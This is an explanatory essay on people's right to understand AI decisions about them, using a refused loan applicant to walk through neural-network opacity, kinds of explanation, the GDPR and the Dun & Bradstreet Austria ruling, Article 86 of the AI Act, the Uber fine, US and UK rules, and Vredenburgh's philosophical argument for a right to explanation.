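# Whether people are entitled to understand AI decisions that affect them, and how far frontier models can be interpreted

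## What does it mean to understand an AI decision?

Banks, employers and public agencies use artificial intelligence to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview, a benefit payment or a visa. Computer scientists in the field of explainable AI develop methods for finding out why a system produced a given output. Lawyers and philosophers argue over whether people have a "right to explanation", a phrase that became common after the European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation in 2016. Both discussions involve the same three parties. The affected person is the one the decision is about, whether or not she uses the system. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system to make or support decisions, and the developer is the one that builds and trains the model.

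A bank could refuse a woman's loan application using either a scorecard or a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. The scorecard is a table that gives points for income, existing debts, missed payments and time in her current job, and the bank refuses the loan because her total is below its cut-off. With the language model, the bank instead submits her whole file, which holds the application form, her bank statements and a letter about a gap in her employment. The model outputs "decline" and a paragraph of reasons, and the bank follows it.

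The language-model version is plausible. *Responsible LLM Deployment for High-Stake Decisions by Decentralized Technologies and Human-AI Interactions* (2025) reports a test of language models as an aid to human underwriters deciding on small-business loans from short written reports. Much of credit scoring falls between the two versions. According to *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), the models that do best on credit benchmarks are gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees.

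### What a neural network is

A language model is a neural network, and a neural network is a long calculation on numbers. Its smallest unit, loosely called a neuron, takes several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function, for instance one that turns negative sums into zero. The number that comes out is the neuron's activation:

activation = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

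The x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, b is a constant and f is the simple function. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer's activations are the next layer's inputs. The weights stay fixed after training, while the activations change with every input.

The scorecard is close to a network with one neuron. *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (Creel, 2020) describes the perceptron of 1958, which outputs one if a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold and zero otherwise. The bank's table of points does the same. A large language model has billions of weights or more. It cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers and sends the lists through many layers. Self-attention uses the numbers for other tokens to update each token's numbers, so the meaning of "missed" in her file can depend on the nearby word "payment".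 The last layer gives a probability for every possible next token, and the software builds the answer by picking one token at a time.

A model's weights are set by training, not entered by hand. Training starts with random weights, gives the network a piece of text, and measures how badly it predicts what comes next. Backpropagation then calculates how a small change in each weight would reduce the error, the software adjusts all the weights accordingly, and the cycle repeats over an enormous amount of text. Further rounds of training shape how the model answers requests. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) stresses that this procedure is not mysterious and that students in a first course often program it themselves. But nobody knows in advance what rule the finished weights will implement.

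A bank's analysts may also fit the points on a scorecard to past loans, so a scorecard, like a language model, can be learned from data. But the analysts choose the input factors (the pieces of information given to the system, such as income), and every weight applies to a named factor. The language model's weights have no such labels. If the network represents missed payments at all, it does so in a pattern of activations that training produced and that someone would have to find. Researchers call such a pattern an internal feature when it stands for something a person can recognise.

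### Three sources of opacity

A system is opaque when people cannot see or understand how it works. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) traces opacity to secrecy, complexity and inscrutability. The paper has since been revised to cover newer models.

Secrecy can affect both versions of the applicant's case. The bank may refuse to publish its table of points, and she may not even know that a table exists. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) points out that neither problem is unique to AI: firms keep many kinds of decision procedures secret to protect an investment or to stop people gaming the rules. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) adds that the decision-maker chooses what to reveal unless the law requires disclosure. In the language-model version, the bank itself may lack information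 about the model. Lazar's example is GPT-4, which was a frontier model in 2023, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models at the time. Its developer, OpenAI, would not disclose what data it had trained the model on or how many parameters (weights and similar numbers) the model had.

Complexity comes from the number of parts. OpenAI released GPT-4 with a 100-page technical paper and a 60-page document on risks, but Lazar argues that even a careful reader of both could not say where a given output came from. It might come from the training data, the initial training, the later tuning with human feedback, or the filters and other software around the model. The bank also adds the instructions it gives the model and whatever program assembles the applicant's file.

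Inscrutability remains even if the developer publishes everything and someone reads it all. Selbst and Barocas describe four mathematical properties that make a model easier to follow, and the scorecard can have most of them. If it is linear, each extra unit of income adds the same number of points. If it is monotonic, more income never lowers the score. If it is continuous, a tiny change in income never causes a jump in the score, though real scorecards often lack this property because they award points by income band. The scorecard also has few dimensions, meaning few input factors. A large neural network isn't guaranteed to have any of these properties. More income might raise one applicant's score and lower another's, depending on hundreds of other details in the file.

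A deeper difficulty is that a network may rely on patterns that correspond to no human concept. Selbst and Barocas mention this in a footnote and set it aside. They thought it less of a worry for credit because experts had handcrafted the inputs, such as length of employment. That was reasonable in 2018, but it no longer holds when a language model processes an applicant's file, because the model forms its own patterns from raw text.

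*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) distinguishes only two kinds of opacity, proprietary secrecy and complexity, and counts the strangeness of learned patterns as part of complexity. Separating strangeness from complexity seems worthwhile because the remedies differ. Better documentation can help with a system of many parts, but it will not turn a learned pattern into an idea that people already have. Opacity also depends on who is looking, since source code that a programmer can read is no use to an applicant who can't.

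### Causes, reasons and motives

Suppose the applicant asks why the bank refused her. In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh distinguishes three kinds of answer. A causal explanation describes what produced the decision, such as her debts lowering her score below the cut-off. A normative explanation gives the reasons meant to justify the decision or the rule behind it. The bank might argue that people with that much debt often fail to repay, and that a loan would leave them worse off. An intentional explanation gives the motives of whoever acted. For instance, a loan officer may have distrusted her letter about the gap in her employment.

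A motive may also be a cause, though Vredenburgh leaves open whether motives are always causes. Many causes, however, are not motives. In her example, Aruna fails to collect a friend from the airport because she is ill, and her illness is a cause of the failure but not a motive she acted on.

Intentional explanation, which explains a decision by the decider's motives or reasons, is an awkward fit for machines. The scorecard has no motives, though the people who adopted it did. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) holds that expecting an AI system to "explain its reasoning" would require attributing far more moral autonomy to it than people now do. Language models complicate this because they write fluently about "their" reasons when asked. Whether that text describes anything that happened in the network is an empirical question.

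Causal and normative explanations differ most when a model relies on something odd. Suppose the bank's model marks down people who fill in the form late at night, and such people really do default more often. The bank could state this cause exactly and still leave the applicant baffled about why it should count against her. Selbst and Barocas call such a rule nonintuitive, and distinguish it from an inscrutable rule, which needs a clear description. The bank's rule is already clear, so the applicant needs an explanation of why the rule is what it is.

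An explanation can also cover one decision or the whole system. If the bank tells her "Your debts were too high", she learns about her own case but not how the bank treats other people with the same debts. The full table of points applies to everyone, but she couldn't tell from it that a clerk had mistyped her income. Creel warns against treating an understanding of one case as an understanding of the system. Some paths through a program happen to be easy to follow, such as one that immediately produces an error message, but following one doesn't make the rest of the program any clearer.

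### Creel's three kinds of transparency

Creel's own proposal is that transparency, the opposite of opacity, comes in three forms. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rule by which a system turns inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the program's code carries out that rule. Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, on particular hardware and with particular data. For the loan applicant they look like this:

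| Transparency | With the scorecard | With the language model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Functional | The table of points and the cut-off | The rule the model applies to loan files, which nobody can write down in full |
| Structural | How the bank's software does the sum, for instance whether it treats an empty income box as zero | How billions of weights together produce "decline" |
| Run | Which figures went in that day, and whether they were hers | The exact text the model received, the version of the model, and any random choice among likely tokens |

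Creel argues that a person can have any one of these without the others. The bank could publish its scorecard and still have a bug in its software. Such bugs do go unnoticed in human-written programs. When cosmologists ran the same model through two standard software packages and compared the results, they found coding errors that their field had not known about. Even a published scorecard and flawless code would not show that the data was bad. Creel's example is the risk scores that some American courts use in bail and sentencing decisions. The scores often draw on prior arrests. Where police arrest one racial group more readily for the same conduct, the arrest data is biased, and reading the algorithm or the code would not reveal it.

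Run transparency is the easiest of the three to get for the language model. A bank that keeps the exact input, the model version and the settings has a good record of what happened, even if nobody can say what rule the model followed. Structural transparency is harder to judge. Anyone who holds the weights can in principle trace every multiplication, and Creel allows that this is one sense of knowing how the code works, at least for smaller networks. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) is stricter, arguing that nobody can know how the weights carry out the algorithm the network has learned, because nobody knows which algorithm it is. They disagree mostly about what "structural transparency" means. Both accept that the arithmetic can be inspected, but that it does not by itself show why this file led to that answer.

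### True, convincing and useful

In the language-model version, the applicant does receive reasons, but they may be persuasive without being faithful, meaning that they satisfy the reader but don't report what actually produced the output. This can happen because many different explanations would fit her file and the decision. If she has debts, "your debts are too high" will sound right to her and to the loan officer, even if the model's output actually depended on the gap in her employment.

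The same risk arises when a bank uses a conventional model that was not designed to be understood and adds a post-hoc explanation, computed after the decision. Such methods typically produce a score for how much each input contributed, and several recent proposals use a language model to turn these scores into prose. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* warns that an ungrounded account of a credit decision can be more persuasive than the correct one because it is fluent.

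Readers' preference for an explanation does not show that it explains the decision. In *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026), expert underwriters and prospective consumers preferred a specially tuned language model's explanations to those of an untuned one, on clarity and trust among other things. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026), which concerns language models' accounts of human choices, argues more generally that predicting a decision, writing a rationale for it and explaining it are separate achievements, and that success at the first two does not establish the third.

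Even a faithful explanation may offer no recourse, meaning steps a person can take to obtain a different decision in future. Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, had 20 language models explain refusals by rule systems whose workings were fully known. In one case, a family applying for American public housing had assets over the limit and also owned a suitable home, either of which was enough to bar them. The model truthfully cited only the assets, but a family that brought its assets under the limit and reapplied would be refused again because of the home. The problem was common where several independent reasons applied. Of the 17,859 explanations that gave at least one sufficient reason in full, 37% cited nothing that the person could have changed to reverse the decision.

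### Who wants to understand, and what for

What counts as understanding depends partly on who is asking. For Lazar, explaining something means giving an audience a justified understanding of it, and what that takes varies with the audience's aims and abilities. Someone who wants to copy a Lego castle, for example, needs to know how the builder put it together, not just feel that they understand it.

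The applicant wants to know whether the bank made a mistake and what she could do differently. She may also want to challenge the refusal so that someone with authority must reconsider it (contestation). Zerilli's *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* gives challenge and appeal as the standard reasons such a person needs to know how a decision was made. The bank, as deployer, wants to know whether the model picks good borrowers and whether it can defend its refusals. A regulator wants to know whether the letter gives the real reason for the refusal, and whether the bank treats whole groups of people lawfully. The developer is looking for faults to fix and may have little interest in any single loan. Members of the public who never applied may still care what rules a powerful institution applies to people like them.

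Current practice does not meet these needs equally. In *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build it and 56 who work on or advise on AI policy. The three groups largely agreed on what transparency should achieve, above all accuracy and privacy. But only 28% of users said that current practice reflected their needs very well, against 53% of builders and 49% of policymakers. The samples are small and not random (the policymakers came mostly through the researchers' own contacts), so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. The survey also did not cover people in the loan applicant's position, who are assessed by a system they never used.

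Wanting to understand a decision is also different from wanting control, which means being able to change the decision or what the system does. In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford (2018) criticise the habit of assuming that seeing a system brings the power to govern it. The applicant could learn exactly why the bank refused her and be unable to do anything about it, while a loan officer who doesn't know how the model works could overrule it and lend her the money.

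## What explanation does the law give a person today?

The refused loan applicant has a clear legal claim to an explanation if she lives in the European Union. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs what organisations may do with personal data. It covers both the bank's scorecard and its language model, because it applies whether or not a system counts as AI.

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. An organisation may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. A bank that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the applicant express her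 view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own safeguards.

Article 15 gives the applicant a right of access. She can ask the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process her data, for a copy of that data. Under paragraph 1(h) she can also find out whether the controller took an automated decision of the kind Article 22 covers. If it did, she can obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the significance and expected consequences of the processing. Articles 13 and 14 require the controller to provide the same information without being asked.

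### The early dispute

Neither Article 15 nor Article 22 contains the word "explanation". It appears in recital 71, part of the preamble, which helps courts interpret the regulation but creates no duties by itself. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued from this that the GDPR creates no right to an explanation, in a 2017 paper whose title begins *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*.

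They distinguished an explanation of how a system works in general from an explanation of one decision. Article 22(3) gives people the right to obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision, but it doesn't mention an explanation. They inferred that the legislators had chosen not to make one binding. Articles 13 and 14 apply around the time the controller obtains the data, before any decision exists, so the controller can only describe the system in general terms. They read Article 15 the same way because it uses the same words, and because "envisaged consequences" refers to future effects rather than a past decision. They concluded that people had only a limited right to be informed.

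Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied the same year in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*. They argued that Articles 13 to 15 already amount to a right to explanation, whatever it is called, because information is meaningful only if the person can use it, for instance to contest a decision. They also doubted that general and individual explanations can be separated so neatly, since someone who knows how a deterministic system turns inputs into outputs, and knows the inputs, can work out why it gave a particular result. This argument is good for the scorecard but weaker for the language model, because nobody can write down the rule that the model applies to loan files.

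### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) settled the main point in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. National courts must follow the CJEU's interpretation of EU law.

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused to conclude or extend a contract, at 10 euros a month, with a woman whom the judgment calls CK. Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-assessment firm, had used an automated system to rate her as not creditworthy enough. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the firm to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The firm had disclosed a score to CK and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It went to court, claiming that a trade secret allowed it to withhold the rest.

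In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that this was not enough. The firm told her nothing more, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, refused to do so, saying the firm had already complied. CK sued again, and the Vienna Administrative Court asked the CJEU what the firm had to provide.

The information that CK had received was also suspicious. It showed her to have very good credit standing, while the profile behind the refusal rated her unable to pay 10 euros a month. The Vienna court appointed an expert, who drew up a list of minimum disclosures:

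- the personal data that went into each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that the firm had assigned to her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

The expert also wanted a list of scores the firm had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so she could check whether the firm's account was true.

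### What the controller must explain

The CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation", covering both how the mechanism works and the result in their case. The Court reasoned mainly from the right's purpose, which is to help people contest automated decisions under Article 22(3). Someone who cannot understand the reasons for a decision is badly placed to contest it. The Court also compared translations of "meaningful", which suggest usefulness (Dutch and Portuguese), relevance (Romanian) or importance (Spanish and Polish), and treated these senses as complementary. Its reading is close to what Selbst and Powles had argued, and by including the result it rejected the view that a general description is enough.

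The controller has to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using the person's data to reach the result. The person must be able to understand which of their data the controller used and, according to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), how it used them. The release isn't binding, but explaining the procedure seems to require explaining how the data were used.

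The GDPR requires an organisation to give information in a concise, intelligible form and in plain language. The organisation should find a simple way to convey the rationale or the criteria behind its decision, however complex the calculation is. The Court held that neither a complex formula, such as an algorithm, nor a description of every step would meet that standard. For profiling like CK's, the judgment suggests that a national court could accept an account of how far different data would have changed the result. The bank might tell the loan applicant, for example, that she would have passed with 300 euros less in monthly debt repayments.

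"Actually" may prove the most demanding word in the test. It means the explanation must be faithful, so a fluent paragraph giving the wrong reason would not comply, even if it satisfied the reader. If Dun & Bradstreet used one profile for the phone operator and sent CK the result of another, it has to explain the difference. The Court did not have to consider the technical question of whether anyone can produce a faithful explanation for a large language model.

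The judgment gives CK less than the expert had proposed. The Vienna court had asked whether she must receive enough information to check its accuracy. The CJEU replied that she can check her personal data under another part of Article 15, but it did not adopt the expert's list or give her a means of testing the explanation. Unless an authority or a court checks the explanation, she largely has to trust the firm. The CJEU left the outcome of her case to the Vienna court, as it always does when a national court refers a question.

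### How trade secrets are weighed

The bank could object, as Dun & Bradstreet did, that an explanation would reveal a trade secret. EU law protects information as a trade secret if people in the relevant trade don't generally know it, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A scoring formula could easily qualify. Austrian law went further and, as a rule, denied people access to their data whenever access would compromise a business or trade secret of the controller or someone else.

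The CJEU held that the GDPR rules out such a blanket exclusion. A firm that thinks an explanation would expose a trade secret, or other people's personal data, must give the allegedly protected information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Under the regulation's preamble, this weighing should not end in a refusal to provide any information at all.

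The applicant might therefore never see the bank's formula, but someone outside the bank would. This is better than letting the firm judge its own claim to secrecy. However, the ruling doesn't list the rights the affected person should have when the authority examines material she can't see, although the Vienna court had asked about them. It also doesn't set a deadline for the firm to submit the material.

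### When a human is involved

The right to this explanation applies only when a decision is solely automated, so a human in the process can take the case outside Article 22. Merely approving the system's proposal isn't enough, and the human must have both the training and the authority to depart from it. On a widespread view, though, Article 22 stops applying once a human properly examines each case, even if she tends to trust the computer too much. Christiane Wendehorst and Julian Dorffner describe the law this way in a 2025 legal opinion published by Austria's social affairs ministry, *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*.

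The CJEU narrowed this gap in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that a score an agency produces automatically is itself an automated decision if another company draws strongly on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. This is why CK could demand an explanation from Dun & Bradstreet, which had scored her, even though the phone operator had refused her the contract. It is less clear how far this reasoning helps someone whose own bank runs the model and then has a loan officer review the output.

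### Article 86 of the AI Act, phrase by phrase

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, creates a second right with a wider reach. Wendehorst and Dorffner describe it as the Act's only individual right for affected persons in the strict sense. The European Parliament added it in June 2023, and there was nothing like it in the European Commission's draft or the member states' negotiating position. The wording below comes from the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a page in the Commission's online guide to the Act.

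The right concerns a decision "taken by the deployer", and the deployer owes the explanation. If the bank buys its model from a developer, the applicant's claim is still against the bank, which would need enough information from the developer to answer her.

A person is owed an explanation only if the deployer decided "on the basis of the output" of the system. Recital 171 narrows this to decisions based mainly on the output. Even so, Wendehorst and Dorffner think the phrase must reach further than Article 22 of the GDPR, because otherwise the legislators would have added nothing. They read it as covering any use of a system that is by its nature capable of substantially influencing the result. Under that reading, a loan officer who weighs the model's recommendation before deciding would still owe the applicant an explanation.

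Only "a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III" counts. The annex covers, among other things, systems for:

- selecting job applicants, and deciding on promotion or dismissal
- admitting people to schools and universities, and assessing them there
- deciding who is entitled to public benefits and services
- assessing individuals' creditworthiness, except to detect financial fraud
- setting risk and prices in life and health insurance
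- prioritising emergency calls
- law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice.

Article 86 leaves out point 2 of the annex, which covers safety components in critical infrastructure. Article 6(3) also removes some listed systems from the high-risk category, for instance because they don't materially influence decisions, and most commentators apply this exemption to Article 86 as well. Wendehorst and Dorffner agree when the system is already exempt as supplied by its provider, but they would not let a deployer avoid the duty to explain by claiming that it used a high-risk system only in a minor way. Otherwise any bank could defeat a request by making a claim the applicant can't check.

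The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must believe it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. Because the wording refers to her own view, she can ask what happened without first proving that the bank violated a right.

She gets "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The GDPR right instead concerns the logic of the processing. The bank could perhaps comply by telling her that a model recommended refusal, that a loan officer reviewed the recommendation, and that the decisive points were her debts and the gap in her employment. But Recital 171 requires an explanation that people can use as a basis for exercising their rights, so a form letter that reads "we use AI to support our decisions" should not be enough.

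EU law, or national law that complies with it, may exempt some uses of AI from the duty under Article 86 or restrict that duty. Article 86 also applies only to the extent that EU law doesn't provide the same right elsewhere. After *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the GDPR already provides that right for solely automated decisions, so Article 86 adds most where a human takes the final decision.

For consumer loans, another EU law may provide a right to an explanation sooner. Under the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, a consumer whose creditworthiness assessment involved automated processing of personal data can obtain a clear explanation of the assessment, give her view and ask the lender for a review. These rights apply even if the decision was not based solely on that processing. The directive required member states to apply these rules from 20 November 2026. Unlike the GDPR, it works through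 national legislation, so the applicant would rely on her own country's version.

### Can anyone use Article 86 yet?

A person probably cannot yet rely on the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act, though the Act's dates suggest otherwise. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, partly because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. The amended Article 113 postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the main rules on high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III. The amendment does not change Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, confirms that the Act's general start date remained 2 August 2026. Going by the dates alone, Article 86 has therefore applied since then.

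But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is in the postponed part of the Act. A bank could argue that no system legally has that status until December 2027. The applicant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which can be read without Article 6. That answer is hard to reconcile with the majority view that the exemptions in Article 6(3) also apply to Article 86, because if they do, "high-risk" presumably means high-risk as Article 6 defines it.

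Article 111(2), on existing systems, is a bigger obstacle. Under the amended text, "this Regulation" applies to operators of high-risk systems already on the market or in service before the new date only if those systems undergo significant design changes from that date onwards. Operators include deployers, and every Annex III system in use today was in service before 2 December 2027, so on a literal reading none of their deployers owes an Article 86 explanation now. *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, describes the provision more narrowly, as limiting the "high-risk obligations" for existing systems. An applicant could use this reading to argue that the legislators wanted to spare firms from redesigning old products, which has little to do with explaining a decision. A court might accept that, but the words "this Regulation" count against her.

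Legal commentary offers little help. The FPF and SRD guides set out the new dates without discussing Article 86. *Zwischen Innovation und Verantwortung*, a 2025 conference presentation by the lawyer Elena Stanciu, gives 2 August 2026 as the start date, but it predates the amendment.

If the literal reading is right, a bank that put its model into service in 2026 and never significantly redesigned it would stay outside Article 86 indefinitely. But providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

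### The Uber fine

The GDPR, by contrast, has already led to large fines. In a decision dated 17 August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros for the way it deactivated drivers' accounts. Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, reported for Reuters that the fine would be the second-largest so far under the GDPR.

The case began in 2020, when the French human rights league (Ligue des droits de l'Homme) filed a collective complaint with the French data protection authority, the CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority took over because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. The incidents took place between 2018 and 2022, according to the official summary from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.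 Uber's systems temporarily blocked drivers whom they flagged for suspected fraud or whose customer ratings were too low. If the ratings stayed low, the block became permanent. Blocked drivers lost their income from Uber.

The CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) states that the Dutch authority treated these as automated decisions because no human took part in them. Uber told Reuters that its policies include human reviews, and it has appealed, so the ruling is not final. The EDPB records that the violations have stopped.

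The fine is for making automated decisions where the law did not allow them (Article 22) and telling drivers too little about them (Article 13), not for refusing an individual driver's request under Article 15(1)(h). The case is good evidence that regulators will punish unlawful automation, but weaker evidence of how they will treat a bank that answers such a request with a poor explanation. The Dutch authority had already fined Uber 10 million euros in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers. The large fine came six years after the first complaint, and in that time a driver would have had to find other work.

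### The United States and the United Kingdom

American law required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit long before the current debate about AI. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must generally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses her, it must state the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. It can't simply say that she failed to reach a qualifying score. The duty is the same whether a person, a scorecard or a neural network made the decision, so American applicants don't have to argue about whether it was "solely automated".

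The notice can still be very short. A lender may write "length of employment" without explaining how or why it counted against her, and the official commentary on Regulation B advises that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help. In the terms of the GDPR judgment, she learns some of the criteria but little about the procedure. She does get this without having to know to ask for it, and many people refused by an automated system would not know to ask.

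Outside credit, states have begun to legislate. In 2025, California's privacy agency finalised regulations on technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They cover significant decisions in areas such as work, housing, education, health care and lending. Businesses that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. A person will then be able to ask about the system's logic and how the business used its output in her case. California's privacy act exempts much of the data that banks hold under federal financial-privacy law, so the rules may help rejected job applicants more than rejected borrowers. Colorado's legislature passed a broader law in 2024 that would require deployers to give reasons for adverse decisions and offer an appeal, but postponed it in 2025, before it took effect.

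The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but later loosened Article 22. Since February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has let organisations make significant decisions solely by automated means on most lawful grounds, with tighter limits for sensitive data, such as health data. A decision counts as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved. The organisation must give the person information about the decision and let her respond, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. British courts may take *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* into account, but it doesn't bind them.

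The EU may also change its own rules. A second, more general Digital Omnibus would amend the GDPR. According to the law firm Garrigues, it was still awaiting approval when the AI amendments appeared in July 2026. The German security firm usd expects agreement in the first half of 2027.

| Who can ask | For what | From whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the EU, a person subject to a solely automated decision with significant effects | The procedure and principles actually applied, and which of her data the controller used (GDPR, Article 15(1)(h)) | The controller, which may be a credit agency | Now |
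| The same person, if the decision rests on a contract or her consent | Human intervention, a hearing and a challenge (GDPR, Article 22(3)) | The controller | Now |
| In the EU, a consumer whose credit assessment involved automated processing | An explanation of the assessment, and a review (Consumer Credit Directive) | The lender | From 20 November 2026, under national law |
| In the EU, a person significantly affected by a decision based on a high-risk system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision (AI Act, Article 86) | The deployer | Probably not before 2 December 2027, and later or never for unchanged existing systems |
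| In the US, a refused credit applicant | The specific principal reasons (Regulation B) | The lender | Now, in the notice or on request |
| In California, a person subject to a significant automated decision | The system's logic and how the business used the output | The business | By 1 January 2027 for systems already in use |
| In the UK, a person subject to a solely automated significant decision | Information about the decision, human intervention and a challenge | The controller | Now |

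## Why might a person be owed an explanation of a decision about them?

Under the GDPR, an affected person's right to an explanation depends largely on whether a human took part in the decision, but under American credit law it doesn't. Choosing between these rules requires some view of why anyone should have the right. Lazar starts with the public's claim on those who hold power over it, while several other philosophers start with the person the decision is about.

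The most detailed argument of this kind is Vredenburgh's, in *The Right to Explanation*. She borrows an account of rights from the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who treats a right as a limit on what individuals and institutions may do at their own discretion. Such limits are a burden, so each one needs a justification. In steps, the argument runs:

1. A limit on decision-makers' discretion amounts to a right if it meets three conditions. It protects a weighty and widespread interest that is under threat, it is necessary (it protects that interest better than the alternatives would), and its cost is tolerable, meaning that nobody could reasonably reject it.
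2. People have an interest in informed self-advocacy, which is the ability to represent their interests and values to decision-makers and to pursue them within an institution.
3. This interest is weighty in hierarchical institutions that people can't avoid, because such institutions are fair and legitimate only if people can advocate for themselves.
4. Opaque algorithms and opaque bureaucracies threaten the interest.
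5. Explanations in terms of an institution's rules protect it better than other information would.
6. Institutions can provide such explanations at a tolerable cost.
7. People therefore have a right to them.

Few readers will deny that people should be able to stand up for themselves. The claims that people need explanations to do so, and that institutions can provide explanations without too much difficulty, need more defence.

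### Informed self-advocacy

Vredenburgh illustrates the lack of an explanation with Franz Kafka's novel *The Trial*. Josef K. is arrested, and neither the officers nor their inspector can tell him why. Almost a year later the authorities execute him, and he still hasn't learned the charge. His fate seems arbitrary, because he could not have obeyed rules he didn't know, and also inevitable, because he can't prove himself innocent of an unnamed crime.

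Josef K. lacks three abilities that together make up informed self-advocacy. Representation is the ability to have one's interests taken into account, for instance by commenting on a proposed rule. Agency is the ability to adapt to the existing rules to get what one wants. Accountability is the ability to get mistakes and unfair treatment corrected. The loan applicant might use all three. She could argue to the bank or its regulator that time spent caring for a child should not count against anyone, pay off a debt before applying again, or point out that a clerk had mistyped her income. Agency also depends on accountability, since planning years ahead makes little sense if a mistake that nobody will correct can ruin the plan.

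Vredenburgh limits the argument to institutions that are hierarchical and non-voluntary. In a hierarchy, some people set rules for others and can punish them for disobedience. Managers may not know how a rule affects the people below them, and those people may not know the rule. An institution is non-voluntary if people can't escape its power, or if it distributes goods too important to give up. Where a home or a degree usually requires a loan, the applicant has no realistic alternative to borrowing, even though nobody forces her to. Punishment is legitimate only if people had a chance to avoid it. Fair competition for jobs requires that candidates be about equally able to find out what counts in the selection.

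Washington, D.C., used a computer model called IMPACT in deciding which teachers to fire. Mathematica Policy Research had built the model to identify weak teachers, and the city adopted it to improve its schools, where only 8% of eighth-graders were working at grade level in mathematics in 2009. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers could find nobody to explain why they had lost their jobs. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher whose colleagues had been fired, asked how the city could justify judging people by "a measure for which you are unable to provide an explanation".

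Bax and Josef K. have the same complaint, although *The Trial* involves no algorithm. So if the argument works, it supports the American rule over the European one. A person still needs to advocate for herself when a loan officer has reviewed the computer's output.

### Why rules and reasons

The explanation a person needs depends on what she wants to do. Vredenburgh thinks people need a normative explanation for representation and accountability, one that states the rule and the main reasons for it. American federal agencies provide something similar when they publish a proposed rule, explain why they want it and invite comments. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission sought comments on repealing net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. If it had only asked whether providers should do this, many people would not have understood the question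 or known what to consider.

To exercise agency, a person needs a causal explanation that combines the decision rule with general facts about what causes the outcomes the rule rewards. For example, a loan applicant needs to know whether the bank compares debts with income or with the size of the loan, and what tends to make people repay their loans. On this view, she does not need to know what caused her own refusal. The proposed moral right is therefore narrower in one respect than the legal right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which covers the procedure "actually applied" to a person's data.

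Vredenburgh doesn't usually require an explanation to include the decision-maker's motives either. American discrimination law often starts from statistics because motives are hard to prove. If a hiring procedure selects members of a protected group at less than four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate, regulators generally treat this as a warning sign, and the employer may have to justify the procedure.

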